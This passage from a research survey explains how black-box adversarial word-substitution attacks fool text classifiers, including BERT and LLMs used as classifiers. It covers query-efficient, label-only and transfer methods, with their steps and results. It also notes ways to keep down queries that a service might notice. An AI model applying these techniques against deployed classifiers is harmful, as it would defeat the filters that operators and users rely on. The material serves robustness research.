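On Yelp, the choice of substitutes and filters affected the success rate more than the search method did. With HowNet substitutes, the ranked attack succeeded 91.9% of the time. With synonym-adjusted word vectors and a strict similarity limit, the same search succeeded 33.7% of the time, and even the swarm search reached only 47.2%. This weakens many earlier claims about better searches. For example, Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat genetic search on IMDB by 99.7% to 97.0% while changing far fewer words, but Yoo and colleagues point out that the two attacks filtered their texts differently.

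### Predicting which versions to test

Genetic and swarm searches keep the good versions they find but make little other use of past queries. Bayesian optimisation uses all past queries to build a statistical model of the classifier's scores. For any untested version, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The attack then tests the versions with the best prospects of improving on the current best, either because the predicted score is high or because the prediction is uncertain, and updates the model with each result.

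To make predictions, the model needs a measure of how much one version reveals about another. Lee and colleagues use

K(s, s′) = σ² × Π exp(−dᵢ/βᵢ)

where dᵢ is 1 if versions s and s′ have different words at position i, and 0 if they have the same word. The constant σ² sets the overall scale. The attack estimates a value of βᵢ for each position from the scores it has seen. If βᵢ is 10, a different word at that position multiplies the similarity by about 0.90. If βᵢ is 0.5, it multiplies it by about 0.14. The model therefore expects changes at some positions to matter much more than changes at others, and it keeps revising this ranking during the attack, whereas TextFooler fixes its ranking at the start.

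A long review has too many positions to model at once, so the attack divides it into blocks of neighbouring words. It searches the most important block first, then the others, and can make another round to revise earlier choices. Once it has flipped the label, it uses more queries to look for a nearby version that is still misclassified but changes fewer words.

Lee and colleagues' Bayesian attack did better than TextFooler on every measure when both used the same substitutes. On MR, it succeeded against BERT 95.7% of the time with 67 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 89.2% of the time with 115. On IMDB, both succeeded on more than 99% of reviews, but the Bayesian attack needed 339 queries instead of 712 and changed 6.1% of the words instead of 8.6%. With HowNet substitutes, the Bayesian attack and the swarm attack both fooled BERT on every IMDB review, but the Bayesian attack used 352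 queries per review and the swarm attack used 113,343.

In one Yelp review, the Bayesian attack changed "fantastic" food to "gorgeous" food and replaced "clean" with "unpolluted". TextFooler changed four words in the same review, including "went" to "turned" in "went there". Neither result reads like ordinary English, but the Bayesian one is closer.

The attacker has to do extra computation. Fitting the model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of past queries, so doubling that number makes this step about eight times slower. Lee and colleagues limit the number of queries used in each fit by fitting each block separately and keeping only a varied sample of earlier versions. With these limits, their attack ran faster than a greedy one against a large model on Yelp, because it made fewer queries and each query was slow. The extra computation is harder to justify when the victim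 model is small and runs on the attacker's own machine.

### Testing groups of words

Attackers can also save queries by deleting larger pieces of text instead of one word at a time. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes a method meant for researchers with little computing power. The method deletes each half of the text separately and picks the half whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence more. It then splits that half in two and repeats the process until it reaches a single word.

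In the 20-word example review, the halves are "I saw this film with my sister last Friday night" and "and we both thought the two leads were superb throughout". Deleting the second half probably lowers the classifier's confidence more, so BinarySelect splits it into "and we both thought the" and "two leads were superb throughout". Three more splits isolate "superb", for a total of five splits and ten queries, compared with 20 queries for deleting each word in turn.

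BinarySelect takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries to find the first word in a text of n words, or around 16 for a 215-word review. In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, it averaged 17.2. Later words take fewer queries because BinarySelect stores the scores of the groups it has already tested. It found ten words with 57.0 queries on average, whereas deleting each word in turn took about 231.

However, BinarySelect's ten words often differ from those found by word-by-word deletion. In 583 of the 1,000 reviews, they did not include the word that deletion had ranked first. If one half of a review contains a single very important word and the other contains several moderately important ones, removing the other half may lower the classifier's confidence more. BinarySelect then searches that half first. It missed the top word less often in the shorter AG News texts, in 255 of 1,000 cases.

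The errors reduce the attack's success. Ghosh and Rusert combined each selection method with WordNet synonyms and allowed at most 15 changed words per text. On IMDB, BinarySelect cut the average number of queries from 317 to 173, but it lowered BERT's accuracy only to 70.0% (a 28% success rate), while word-by-word deletion lowered it to 54.4% (a 44% success rate). Counting queries from failed attempts, word-by-word deletion needed about 710 queries per flipped review and BinarySelect about 610, a saving of about 15%, compared with 45% per attempt. The result was better on Yelp, where BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries and had a success rate of 47% instead of 53%. On AG News there was no saving.

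BinarySelect also becomes inefficient when an attack needs to change many words. It may test every word as well as every group of words, which takes about 2n queries for a text of n words, instead of n. With no limit on changes, it used 526 queries per IMDB review against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Word-by-word deletion used 407 and was slightly more successful.

Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker could get the average down to 341 by using BinarySelect only on reviews that needed 30 changes or fewer, but an attacker does not know in advance which reviews those are. When Ghosh and Rusert tried to predict this from the classifier's initial confidence, the average was 419 or more, slightly worse than using word-by-word deletion on every review.

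Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, instead combined the two methods within each text. Their hybrid method splits a text into N parts, then keeps splitting the most important part until it is shorter than 10% of the original text. It then tests the words in that part by deleting them one at a time. With N = 3, a 215-word review shrinks to parts of about 72, 24 and then 8 words. This takes nine queries, and testing the last eight words brings the total to 17. BinarySelect uses about as many queries to find its first word, but the hybrid method gives the attacker scores for eight words instead of two.

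A sentence-level version deletes whole sentences first to avoid cutting phrases in half. A "dynamic" version chooses N by the text's length, using the values that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts.

Against DistilBERT on IMDB, the sentence-level hybrid with N = 3 used 362 queries, word-by-word deletion 425, the dynamic method on its own 456, and BinarySelect 484. All four succeeded 98% or 99% of the time. The hybrid used 15% fewer queries than word-by-word deletion but changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. Belde and colleagues emphasise the saving of about 25% over BinarySelect, which was the less efficient of the two older methods here.

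Results were mixed against larger language models used as classifiers. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, the sentence-level hybrid with N = 6 cut the average number of queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. Against Llama 3, it averaged 436 queries, slightly more than the 430 for word-by-word deletion. Combining the dynamic and hybrid methods reduced this only to 415, and the combination's success rate against GPT-2 was only 69%.

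There is a limit to what any of these methods can save, since they only make it cheaper to decide where to change the text. The attacker still has to test the substitutes. The table compares query counts for IMDB reviews, which average about 215 words:

| Experiment | Method | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: BERT | TextFooler | 85% | 1,134 |
| Lee and colleagues: BERT, TextFooler's substitutes | TextFooler | 99% | 712 |
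| | Bayesian | nearly 100% | 339 |
| Lee and colleagues: BERT, HowNet | Particle swarm | 100% | 113,343 |
| | Bayesian | 100% | 352 |
| Ghosh and Rusert: BERT, WordNet, at most 15 changes | Word-by-word deletion | 44% | 317 |
| | BinarySelect | 28% | 173 |
| Belde and colleagues: DistilBERT, WordNet, no limit | Word-by-word deletion | 99% | 425 |
| | BinarySelect | 98% | 484 |
| | Sentence-level hybrid | 98% | 362 |

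Query counts are directly comparable only within the same experiment. The two TextFooler results differ by more than 400 queries, although both are for BERT on IMDB. Belde and colleagues average over successful attacks only, which leaves out the reviews where an attack used many queries and still failed.

### Preparing substitutions in advance

All of these attacks start from scratch with each new text, even though substitutions that work on one text often work on others. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of effective substitutions for sentiment classifiers before attacking their test texts. They were concerned that a service might notice an account that sends many similar queries.

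To build the dictionary, they took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, leaving out function words and names. For each one they chose 100 reviews that contained it, ran a modified TextFooler on them many times and recorded which substitutions helped to flip the label. They then gave each substitution a score that combined several things:

- how far it lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label
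- how much it contributed according to LIME, a tool that explains a classifier's decisions by fitting a simple linear model to its answers on altered texts
- how often it had flipped a label, as a share of all the times the program had replaced the original word
- how much it changed the meaning, which was meant to count against it

A further adjustment rewarded or penalised substitutions according to their past success.

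Positive and negative texts have separate dictionaries, because few substitutions work in both directions. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but changing "brainy" to "brilliant" does not reliably do the opposite. Enhos and colleagues reversed the substitutions in one dictionary and found only about a 5% overlap with the other.

The attack first queries the classifier for the text's label, which determines the dictionary to use. It then finds the parts of the text that contain high-scoring words and applies the best substitutions one at a time until the label flips or it has tried 30. Finally, it undoes each change in turn and keeps the original word wherever the label stays flipped.

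This attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries, about 30% fewer than TextFooler, its closest competitor. TextFooler therefore needed only about 39 queries. Since it sends one query for every word before it replaces anything, the test texts were probably much shorter than a typical IMDB review, so the 27.49 figure is not comparable to the hundreds of queries in the table above.

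It also leaves out the preparation. Enhos and colleagues describe running the modified TextFooler until it succeeded 100 times on each review, which would mean two million successful attacks for 200 words with 100 reviews per word. They estimate that a full dictionary takes less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor, but this appears to count only the scoring of about 250,000 word pairs.

Preparation on this scale is practical for an attacker who has a copy of the victim model and plans to attack many texts. Sending that many queries to an online service would attract the attention the attack is meant to avoid. Enhos and colleagues therefore also tested dictionaries built on a similar model, which an attacker can query freely before attacking the victim itself.

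## Attacks that see only the predicted label

TextFooler cannot work against a service that returns only a label. Deleting or replacing a single word rarely flips the label, so the attacker cannot tell which words matter or which substitutes are worth keeping.

Most label-only attacks therefore start by changing the text until the classifier gets it wrong, then make the text as similar to the original as they can while keeping the label wrong. The attacker can measure similarity with a sentence encoder on their own machine, so they need the victim classifier only to check whether the label is still wrong, which doesn't require scores.

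### Damage and repair

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced the procedure that most later attacks copy:

1. Pick 30% of the positions in the text at random. Go through them, replacing each word with a random choice from its 50 nearest neighbours in the synonym-adjusted vectors, and stop as soon as the label flips. If it never flips, the attack has failed.
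2. Put each original word back on its own to see whether the label stays wrong. Rank the words that pass this test by how similar the restored text is to the original, then restore them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.
3. Look for better substitutes for the words that are still changed.

Suppose a classifier labels "My sister and I thought the two leads were superb throughout" positive. The attack might change "thought" to "figured" and "leads" to "leashes", which leaves the label positive, and then "superb" to "sumptuous", which turns it negative. The label is now wrong, but three of the 11 words have changed, so the attack tests restoring each one separately. Restoring "superb" makes the label positive again, so "sumptuous" stays for now. Restoring either of the other two words leaves the label negative. Restoring "leads" improves the similarity score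 more, so the attack does that first. If restoring "thought" as well would make the label positive again, "figured" stays.

In the third step, the attack tries other substitutes for "superb". "Excellent" brings back the correct label, so the attack rejects it. "Magnificent" keeps the label negative and is closer to the original. With "magnificent" in place, the attack may also be able to restore "thought", leaving a single changed word. All this takes about ten queries.

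Maheshwary and colleagues used a genetic search for the third step. It resembles the score-based genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, but favours versions that are similar to the original instead of ones that lower the classifier's confidence. The search keeps 30 misclassified versions of the text. It combines pairs of them into new versions and discards any that the classifier labels correctly. It then picks a changed word in each new version and tries to restore the original word. If that fails, it tests every available synonym and keeps the best. One generation can therefore take up to about 1,500 queries, and the search can run for 100 generations.

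The label-only attack cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 7.4% by changing 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, cut it to 11.5% and changed 16.7%. On IMDB, the label-only attack cut accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed about half as many words.

The two attacks ran under different conditions, so these figures don't show that labels are more useful than scores. TextFooler stops at its first success and never undoes a change, while Maheshwary and colleagues set no query budget and kept repairing the text after a success. TextFooler also rejects any text below a minimum sentence similarity. The genetic attack tries to raise similarity but sets no minimum, and its average on MR was only 0.67.

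Most of the reduction in changed words comes from restoring the original ones. On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, restoring original words lowered this to 6.0%, and the genetic search lowered it to 3.1%.

### Guiding the repair

An attacker with a limited number of queries cannot test 30 versions of every text, so later methods keep one version and estimate which substitutes would improve it. Each substitute has a vector, so the attacker can look for a direction in the vector space that leads to better substitutes.

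Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, describe an altered text by a table P with one row for each word. Row pᵢ is the vector of the substitute minus the vector of the original word, so it is zero for an unchanged word. The attack tries to minimise

L(P) = −λ₁ × sim(x, x′) + λ₂ × Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ × Σ|γᵢ|

while the label stays wrong. Here sim(x, x′) is the similarity between the original and altered texts, γᵢ is the magnitude of row i, and the three λs are weights that the attacker chooses. The second term favours substitutes close to the original words. The third pushes small changes all the way to zero, which restores the original word.

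In each round, TextHoaxer adds a small random amount to every row of P and converts the result to the nearest synonyms. If the new text is more similar to the original, the attack moves P in the direction of that random change. Otherwise, it moves P in the opposite direction.

Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack*, object that random directions may lead to only some of the available synonyms. LeapAttack samples k actual synonyms for a changed word instead, and queries the victim with each. Let dₗ be the vector from the current substitute to synonym l, and let μₗ be 1 if the label stays wrong with that synonym and −1 if the correct label returns. With μ̄ as the average of these values, the estimated direction is

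g = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ (μₗ − μ̄) × dₗ

The attack then switches to the synonym that lies closest to this direction. For example, if three of four synonyms keep the label wrong, μ̄ is 0.5. The three successful synonyms each have a weight of 0.5 and the other has −1.5, so the direction points towards the three and away from the fourth. If all four produce the same label, every weight is zero and the queries give no direction. LeapAttack therefore first restores as many original words as it can, because in a text that is only just misclassified, some synonyms will probably keep the label wrong and others will not.

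*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changed both parts of the repair. Earlier attacks rank the original words once and restore them in that order, although each restoration changes how much the others would help. HQA-Attack recalculates the similarities after every restoration. This can take many queries, because it may have to test several words before finding one it can restore. For ten changed words, the worst case is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 queries.

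For each word that stays changed, HQA-Attack then does the following:

1. It tests five random synonyms of the original word on the victim. Among those that keep the label wrong, it picks the one that makes the text most similar to the original. This is the "transition word".
2. It takes five synonyms of the transition word and measures how much each would raise or lower the similarity. This needs no queries.
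3. It averages the vectors from the transition word to these five, counting those that lower the similarity in reverse. The result is a direction in which similarity should rise.
4. It picks the synonym of the original word that best fits this direction and still keeps the label wrong.

With a limit of 1,000 queries per text against BERT on AG News, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 15.8% for TextHoaxer, 16.1% for LeapAttack and 17.8% for the genetic attack. On MR, the gap between HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer was smaller (11.1% and 11.9%). The genetic attack did worse because of the query limit, changing 14.5% of the words on MR, compared with the 10.7% that Maheshwary and colleagues had reported without a limit.

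The estimated direction adds less than the rest of the method. Liu and colleagues tested a version that restored words in the same way but then chose at random among the synonyms that kept the label wrong. Against a convolutional network on MR, this version changed 11.7% of the words and the full method changed 11.2%. The difference was larger on AG News, where the two changed 11.3% and 8.8%.

HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer changed almost the same share of words (7.12% and 7.18%) in a test on Google Cloud's sentiment service, with 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. HQA-Attack's texts scored higher on similarity (81.8% versus 76.1%), but the attack uses that score to choose its words.

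All these comparisons leave out the success rate, because the methods share the same random start. The repair accepts only texts that the victim mislabels, so it cannot turn a successful start into a failure, and it has nothing to work on if the start never flips the label. Ye and colleagues say that the random start finds the upper bound on the success rate, but this is true only of attacks that begin from the same random replacements. Another draw of synonyms might flip the label of a text on which the first draw failed.

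### LBA: deciding which texts are worth a query

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier methods are too greedy because they rarely reconsider a position once they have settled it, and so can miss good combinations of changes. Their attack, LBA ("Low-query Budget hard-label Attack"), repeatedly revisits all the positions that are still changed after the random start and a first round of restoration.

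In each step, LBA picks one of these positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it. Before spending a query, it calculates a chance of accepting the proposal:

α = min(1, [A(x′) × Q(x′) × g(x\*|x′)] / [A(x\*) × Q(x\*) × g(x′|x\*)])

Here x\* is the current text and x′ is the proposed one. A depends on how often changes at a position have coincided with a wrong label, and Q measures the quality of the text. The two g terms are a correction based on sentence similarity, which usually makes little difference. LBA draws a random number between 0 and a fixed limit, and accepts the proposal if α exceeds that number. It queries the victim only about accepted proposals, so a rejected one uses some computation but no queries. If the victim returns a wrong label, LBA tries to restore more original words and updates its best result.

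To calculate A, LBA counts how often each position has been among the changes that produced a wrong label, then applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each count and divides each result by their sum. If the count is 3 for "superb" and 1 for "thought", the score for "superb" is e³/e¹ = e², or about 7.4, times as high. If the current text came from a change to "superb" and the proposal changes "thought", the ratio of the A terms is 1/7.4, or about 0.14. If the proposal also raises Q from 0.5 to 0.6 and the correction makes no difference, α is 1.2/7.4, or about 0.16. With random numbers between 0 and 1, LBA would accept the proposal about one time in six.

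A position with ten more flips than another has a score about 22,000 times as high, so LBA can become almost as greedy as the methods it is meant to improve on.

Q is a weighted sum of four measures: the reduction in changed words since the start (weight 0.50), sentence similarity (0.25), a grammar check (0.15) and a perplexity term (0.10). As printed, the formula for the perplexity term rewards less fluent text, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intend. This is probably a mistake in the formula, and the term has the smallest weight anyway.

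Attackers had already tried to learn the importance of words from labels alone. *TextHacker*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, estimates it from how substitutions in an already misclassified text change the predicted label. LBA adds the use of such estimates to reject proposals before querying the classifier.

Guo and colleagues tested budgets as low as 50 queries per text, including those used by the random start. With 50 queries against BERT on MR, every attack that shared the start succeeded on 90.66% of texts. With 150 queries, they all succeeded on 94.61%. The attacks differed only in how much of the text they changed:

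| Attack | Words changed, 50 queries | Similarity, 50 queries | Words changed, 150 queries | Similarity, 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 31.0% | 0.720 | 24.1% | 0.775 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 0.761 | 14.4% | 0.874 |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 0.774 | 14.7% | 0.866 |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 0.794 | 15.8% | 0.853 |
| LBA | 14.0% | 0.848 | 12.1% | 0.874 |

The attacks therefore have to be compared on quality, and LBA is clearly better when queries are scarce. In a 20-word review, it changed about three words, while the others changed four to six. With 150 queries, HQA-Attack changed nearly as few words as LBA and matched it on similarity. LBA kept a larger lead on long texts. On IMDB with 1,000 queries, it changed 3.7% of the words, compared with 8.8% for the next best label-only attack.

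With 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the MR reviews, even though it had access to confidence scores. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words. By contrast, a label-only attack counts as successful even if it has replaced a third of the text.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the counts help by running LBA without them on MR. The share of accepted proposals that produced a wrong label fell from 29% to about 22%, and the share of changed words rose from 14.0% to 16.6%. Even with the counts, about seven in ten of the queries on accepted proposals go to texts that the victim labels correctly. The paper gives the budget for this test as 100 queries, but the results for the full method match those for 50.

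LBA also performed best against language models used as classifiers. The table shows results with 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp. The last column gives the label-only attack that came closest to LBA.

| Victim | Dataset | Success, all attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | MR | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% |
| | Yelp | 63.1% | 12.9% | 27.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | MR | 96.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
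| | Yelp | 74.7% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| "GPT-4o" | MR | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% |
| | Yelp | 50.7% | 22.3% | 31.4% |

It is unclear which OpenAI model the last two rows describe. The paper calls it GPT-4o in the results, but its list of victim models has "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which looks like a text-to-speech model. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna are small models from 2023, so the results may be weak evidence about current models.

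The changes are also easy to notice. Changing 22.3% of an average Yelp review means replacing about 34 words. In a restaurant review that fooled LLaMA 2, LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks". However, Guo and colleagues had people and GPT-4o label samples of the altered texts, which tests validity more directly than a similarity score does.

### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold a label in place

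PivotAttack first looks for a small group of words, the "pivot set", that largely determines the classifier's label. If these words are kept, the label should stay the same after almost any change to the others. The attack then changes the words in the pivot set.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a phrase from MR, "shaping one great character interaction throughline". The program keeps "great" and repeatedly masks random selections of the other words, querying the victim each time. The share of these queries that return the original label is the "retention precision" of "great". No other single word has a higher retention precision, but it is still below the required threshold, so the program tries adding each other word in turn. "Great" and "character" together pass the threshold and become the pivot set.

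Estimating these shares takes many queries. If nine out of ten masked texts keep the label, the true share could still be well below 90%. PivotAttack measures this uncertainty with

d(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the observed share and q is a possible true share. In its simplest version, the method treats q as plausible if d(p, q) is less than −log(δ)/N, where N is the number of queries and δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ = 0.1 and nine labels kept out of ten, the lowest plausible share is about 60%. With 90 out of 100, it is about 82%.

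An attacker with only 100 queries cannot test every group of words this thoroughly. PivotAttack therefore treats choosing which group to test as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. It spends its queries on groups whose ranking is still uncertain and ignores those that are clearly worse. It also saves queries by giving up early on texts whose label rarely changes when it masks random words. The search for pivot words can use only some of the queries, and when those run out, the attack returns the best group found so far.

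Next, PivotAttack replaces the pivot words with neighbours from the synonym-adjusted vectors, choosing the versions closest to the original text. If it has queries left, it moves on to the other words.

The reasoning behind this method has a gap, because a word can be sufficient to keep a label without being necessary for it. If a review calls the leads "superb" and the script "wonderful", either word may keep the label positive when the program masks the other, in which case changing only "superb" would not change the label. In tests against a recurrent network with 100 queries, choosing the pivot words at random lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Finding the pivot words therefore helps, but most of the attack's success does not depend on it.

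With 100 queries against BERT on MR, PivotAttack succeeded 47.5% of the time and changed 5.9% of the words. The best of seven other label-only attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time. Against Gemma 3, an open Google model that Liang and colleagues prompted to choose labels, PivotAttack succeeded on 62.2% of MR reviews and the best alternative on 60.3%.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B differed greatly between the prompted and fine-tuned versions:

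| Dataset | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| SST-2 | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Yelp | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Yahoo | 93.5% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model harder to fool on all four datasets. PivotAttack's 93.5% success rate on Yahoo was only slightly above TextHacker's 93.1%, and all seven of the other attacks succeeded more than 82% of the time.

### How limits change the success rate

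PivotAttack's success rates look poor beside the 90% or more in Guo and colleagues' tests. The main reason is that Liang and colleagues limit how many words an attack may change. Chen, Xiao and Liang set even stricter limits in a 2026 paper on combining attacks, *OASIS*. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes at most 10% of the words and the similarity score is at least 0.9. The table shows what happened to two attacks under different rules:

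| Experiment | Attack | Victim and dataset | Queries | Limits on changes | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | TextHoaxer | BERT, MR | 100 | none on the final text | 93.6% | 16.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | TextHoaxer | BERT, MR | 100 | share of words | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | HQA-Attack | BERT, AG News | 300 | none on the final text | 87.7% | 14.9% |
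| Chen and colleagues | HQA-Attack | DistilBERT, AG News | 1,000 | 10% of words, similarity 0.9 | 32.5% | 6.0% |

The experiments used different samples and separately trained victim models, but these differences probably don't explain gaps of more than 50 percentage points. HQA-Attack did much worse in the last row even though it had over three times as many queries. In its original test on AG News, its altered texts had an average similarity of 0.738, so most would probably have fallen below the 0.9 limit.

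A limit on the share of words an attack may change is also stricter for short texts. Under a 10% limit, no attack can succeed on a sentence of nine words or fewer, because changing even one word exceeds the limit. The same limit allows 21 changes in an average IMDB review.

### OASIS: running several attacks in turn

Attacks that search in different ways often succeed on different texts, so OASIS runs three attacks in a fixed order with a shared budget of 1,000 queries. If one attack fails or its result breaks the limits, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries.

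To choose the order, Chen and colleagues tested sequences drawn from seven label-only attacks on 100 MR reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. They used a genetic search to find sequences that succeeded often and changed few words, then a scoring rule to pick a compromise between the two aims. The chosen order was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a surrogate model to find important words without querying the victim model, and a masked language model to suggest substitutes.

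Chen and colleagues say that testing every sequence would be impractical. But there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to choose and order three attacks from seven. A genetic search with 30 sequences over ten generations could test more than that.

They used the same order against all the other victims and datasets. These are the success rates against Qwen2.5 under the strict limits, for each attack on its own and for the full sequence:

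| Version | Dataset | HQA-Attack | VIWHard | TextHacker | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | SST-2 | 18.5% | 45.4% | 17.1% | 48.7% |
| | AG News | 19.3% | 45.4% | 19.5% | 60.4% |
| | Yahoo | 18.7% | 38.5% | 14.2% | 51.5% |
| | Yelp | 16.1% | 36.1% | 13.4% | 40.1% |
| Fine-tuned | SST-2 | 37.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| | AG News | 40.4% | 14.6% | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| | Yahoo | 55.8% | 20.7% | 23.3% | 56.5% |
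| | Yelp | 61.3% | 10.4% | 32.0% | 64.2% |

VIWHard was by far the best of the three against the prompted model, and HQA-Attack was by far the best against the fine-tuned one. An attacker who does not know how a service built its classifier would therefore benefit from trying both. The advantage is smaller for an attacker who knows which attack suits the model. Against the fine-tuned model, OASIS beat HQA-Attack by between 0.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Against the prompted model, another attack, LimeAttack, came within about two points of OASIS on three of the four datasets.

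On SST-2 and AG News, OASIS succeeded less often against the fine-tuned model than against the version without fine-tuning, but on Yahoo and Yelp it succeeded more often.

In one example, a later attack succeeded after an earlier one failed. HQA-Attack began a film review with "harmoniously speaking" and changed "territory" to "realm". OASIS rejected the result because two changes in about 18 words exceed the 10% limit. VIWHard then fooled the classifier with "smoothly speaking" and left "territory" unchanged. This version met both limits, although "smoothly speaking" is unnatural English.

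The order of the attacks can matter because one that uses many queries leaves fewer for the next. When the search used success rate as its only criterion, it selected VIWHard, then HQA-Attack, then TextHoaxer. This sequence succeeded on only 27.3% of Yahoo questions against the fine-tuned model, less than half the rate of HQA-Attack alone.

However, another comparison casts doubt on the precision of these results. Chen and colleagues also ran the three attacks that had done best individually in sequence, starting with HQA-Attack. The sequence succeeded on 49.5% of the Yahoo questions, seven points below OASIS. But HQA-Attack alone had succeeded on 55.8%, and adding two more attacks after it should not lower that figure. Either HQA-Attack had fewer queries in the sequence than on its own, or the results vary by several points between runs. If they vary that much, many of OASIS's smaller leads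 could be due to chance.

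## Attacks prepared on substitute models

An attacker who cannot send even a hundred queries to the victim model can search for an adversarial text on a surrogate model. Because they control the surrogate, they can query it as often as they like and read its confidence scores, then send only the finished text to the victim. This transfer attack works only if a text that fools the surrogate also fools the victim.

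### Why attacks transfer

Classifiers often share mistakes because they learned from similar texts. If "superb" appears in hundreds of positive training reviews and "sumptuous" in hardly any, many models will treat only "superb" as strong evidence of praise. Replacing "superb" with "sumptuous" can then mislead all of them.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 classifiers. They attacked each model with PWWS, a greedy method that uses WordNet synonyms, and tried 500 of the successful texts on the other models. These are the average shares of AG News texts that fooled the second model:

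| Prepared on | Tried on LSTM (recurrent network) | Tried on CNN (convolutional network) | Tried on BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even between models of the same type, fewer than half of the texts transferred. Texts prepared on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs almost twice as often as texts prepared on LSTMs fooled BERT-type models. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, which makes it harder to change their predictions by altering only a few.

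Differences in tokenisation weaken transfer the most. A word-level model looks up "sumptuous" as a single entry, BERT may split it into fragments, and a character-level model processes it letter by letter, so the same substitution can affect each model differently. Yuan and colleagues first measured how often attacks transferred between two copies of the same model with different random starting points. Changing the tokenisation lowered that rate by 28.6 percentage points on AG News, compared with 19.7 for the architecture, 8.5 for the word vectors and 6.6 for the number of layers. A genetic attack produced the same order, but changing the tokenisation lowered the rate by only 3 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack.

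Shared training data does not guarantee transfer. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) reports that 41% of adversarial texts fooled a second model trained on the same dataset. For the TextBugger attack on Twitter data, the figure was 29%.

### Phrases and rules that work on many texts

In 2019, Eric Wallace and others described universal triggers, an early way to reuse an attack. A universal trigger is a short phrase that causes errors when an attacker adds it to almost any text. The attacker uses a surrogate model's gradients to find a phrase that raises the average error over many texts, and can then add it to new texts without further search.

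*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that read more like ordinary English. Triggers prepared on an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews, originally about 92%, by 14% to 51%. They also lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different set of reviews by 18% to 34%. However, a trigger phrase reused in hundreds of messages is easy to block once somebody notices it.

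Yuan and colleagues derived reusable word-replacement rules from attacks on a small group of surrogate models. They attacked the surrogates together by averaging their outputs, since a text that fools several different models is more likely to fool another. In a news item about tax cuts, the rules changed "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", and all 63 classifiers got the topic wrong.

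Such examples are rare. In the SEP-Attack paper's tests against BERT on AG News, the rules succeeded on only 22.4% of texts, even with ten attempts per text. The rules do not depend on what the rest of the text says.

### SEP-Attack

SEP-Attack also uses a group of surrogates, but searches separately for each text. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues used ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are relatives of BERT, together with an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attack tries to lower a weighted score:

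δ = Σ wₙ × [Pₙ(correct label) − Pₙ(strongest wrong label)]

Here Pₙ is the confidence of surrogate n, and wₙ is its weight. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.8 on the first of two surrogates and by 0.2 on the second. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, δ is 0.74, and the search mostly looks for changes that affect the first surrogate. Reversing the weights lowers δ to 0.26 and makes the search concentrate on the second.

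The attacker does not know which surrogate most resembles the victim, so SEP-Attack uses four sets of surrogate weights that differ as much as possible. It generates many sets at random and favours combinations with a large determinant, which is close to zero when the sets are similar. For two surrogates, the sets (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 0.64, while (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9) score 0.03.

For each set of weights, the attack does the following:

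1. It deletes each word in turn to estimate its importance, then draws an order at random that favours the important words.
2. It replaces words in that order with the synonyms that lower δ most, until it has changed 20% of the text.
3. It restores the original words one at a time, each time choosing the one whose return leaves δ lowest, until at most 15% of the words differ.
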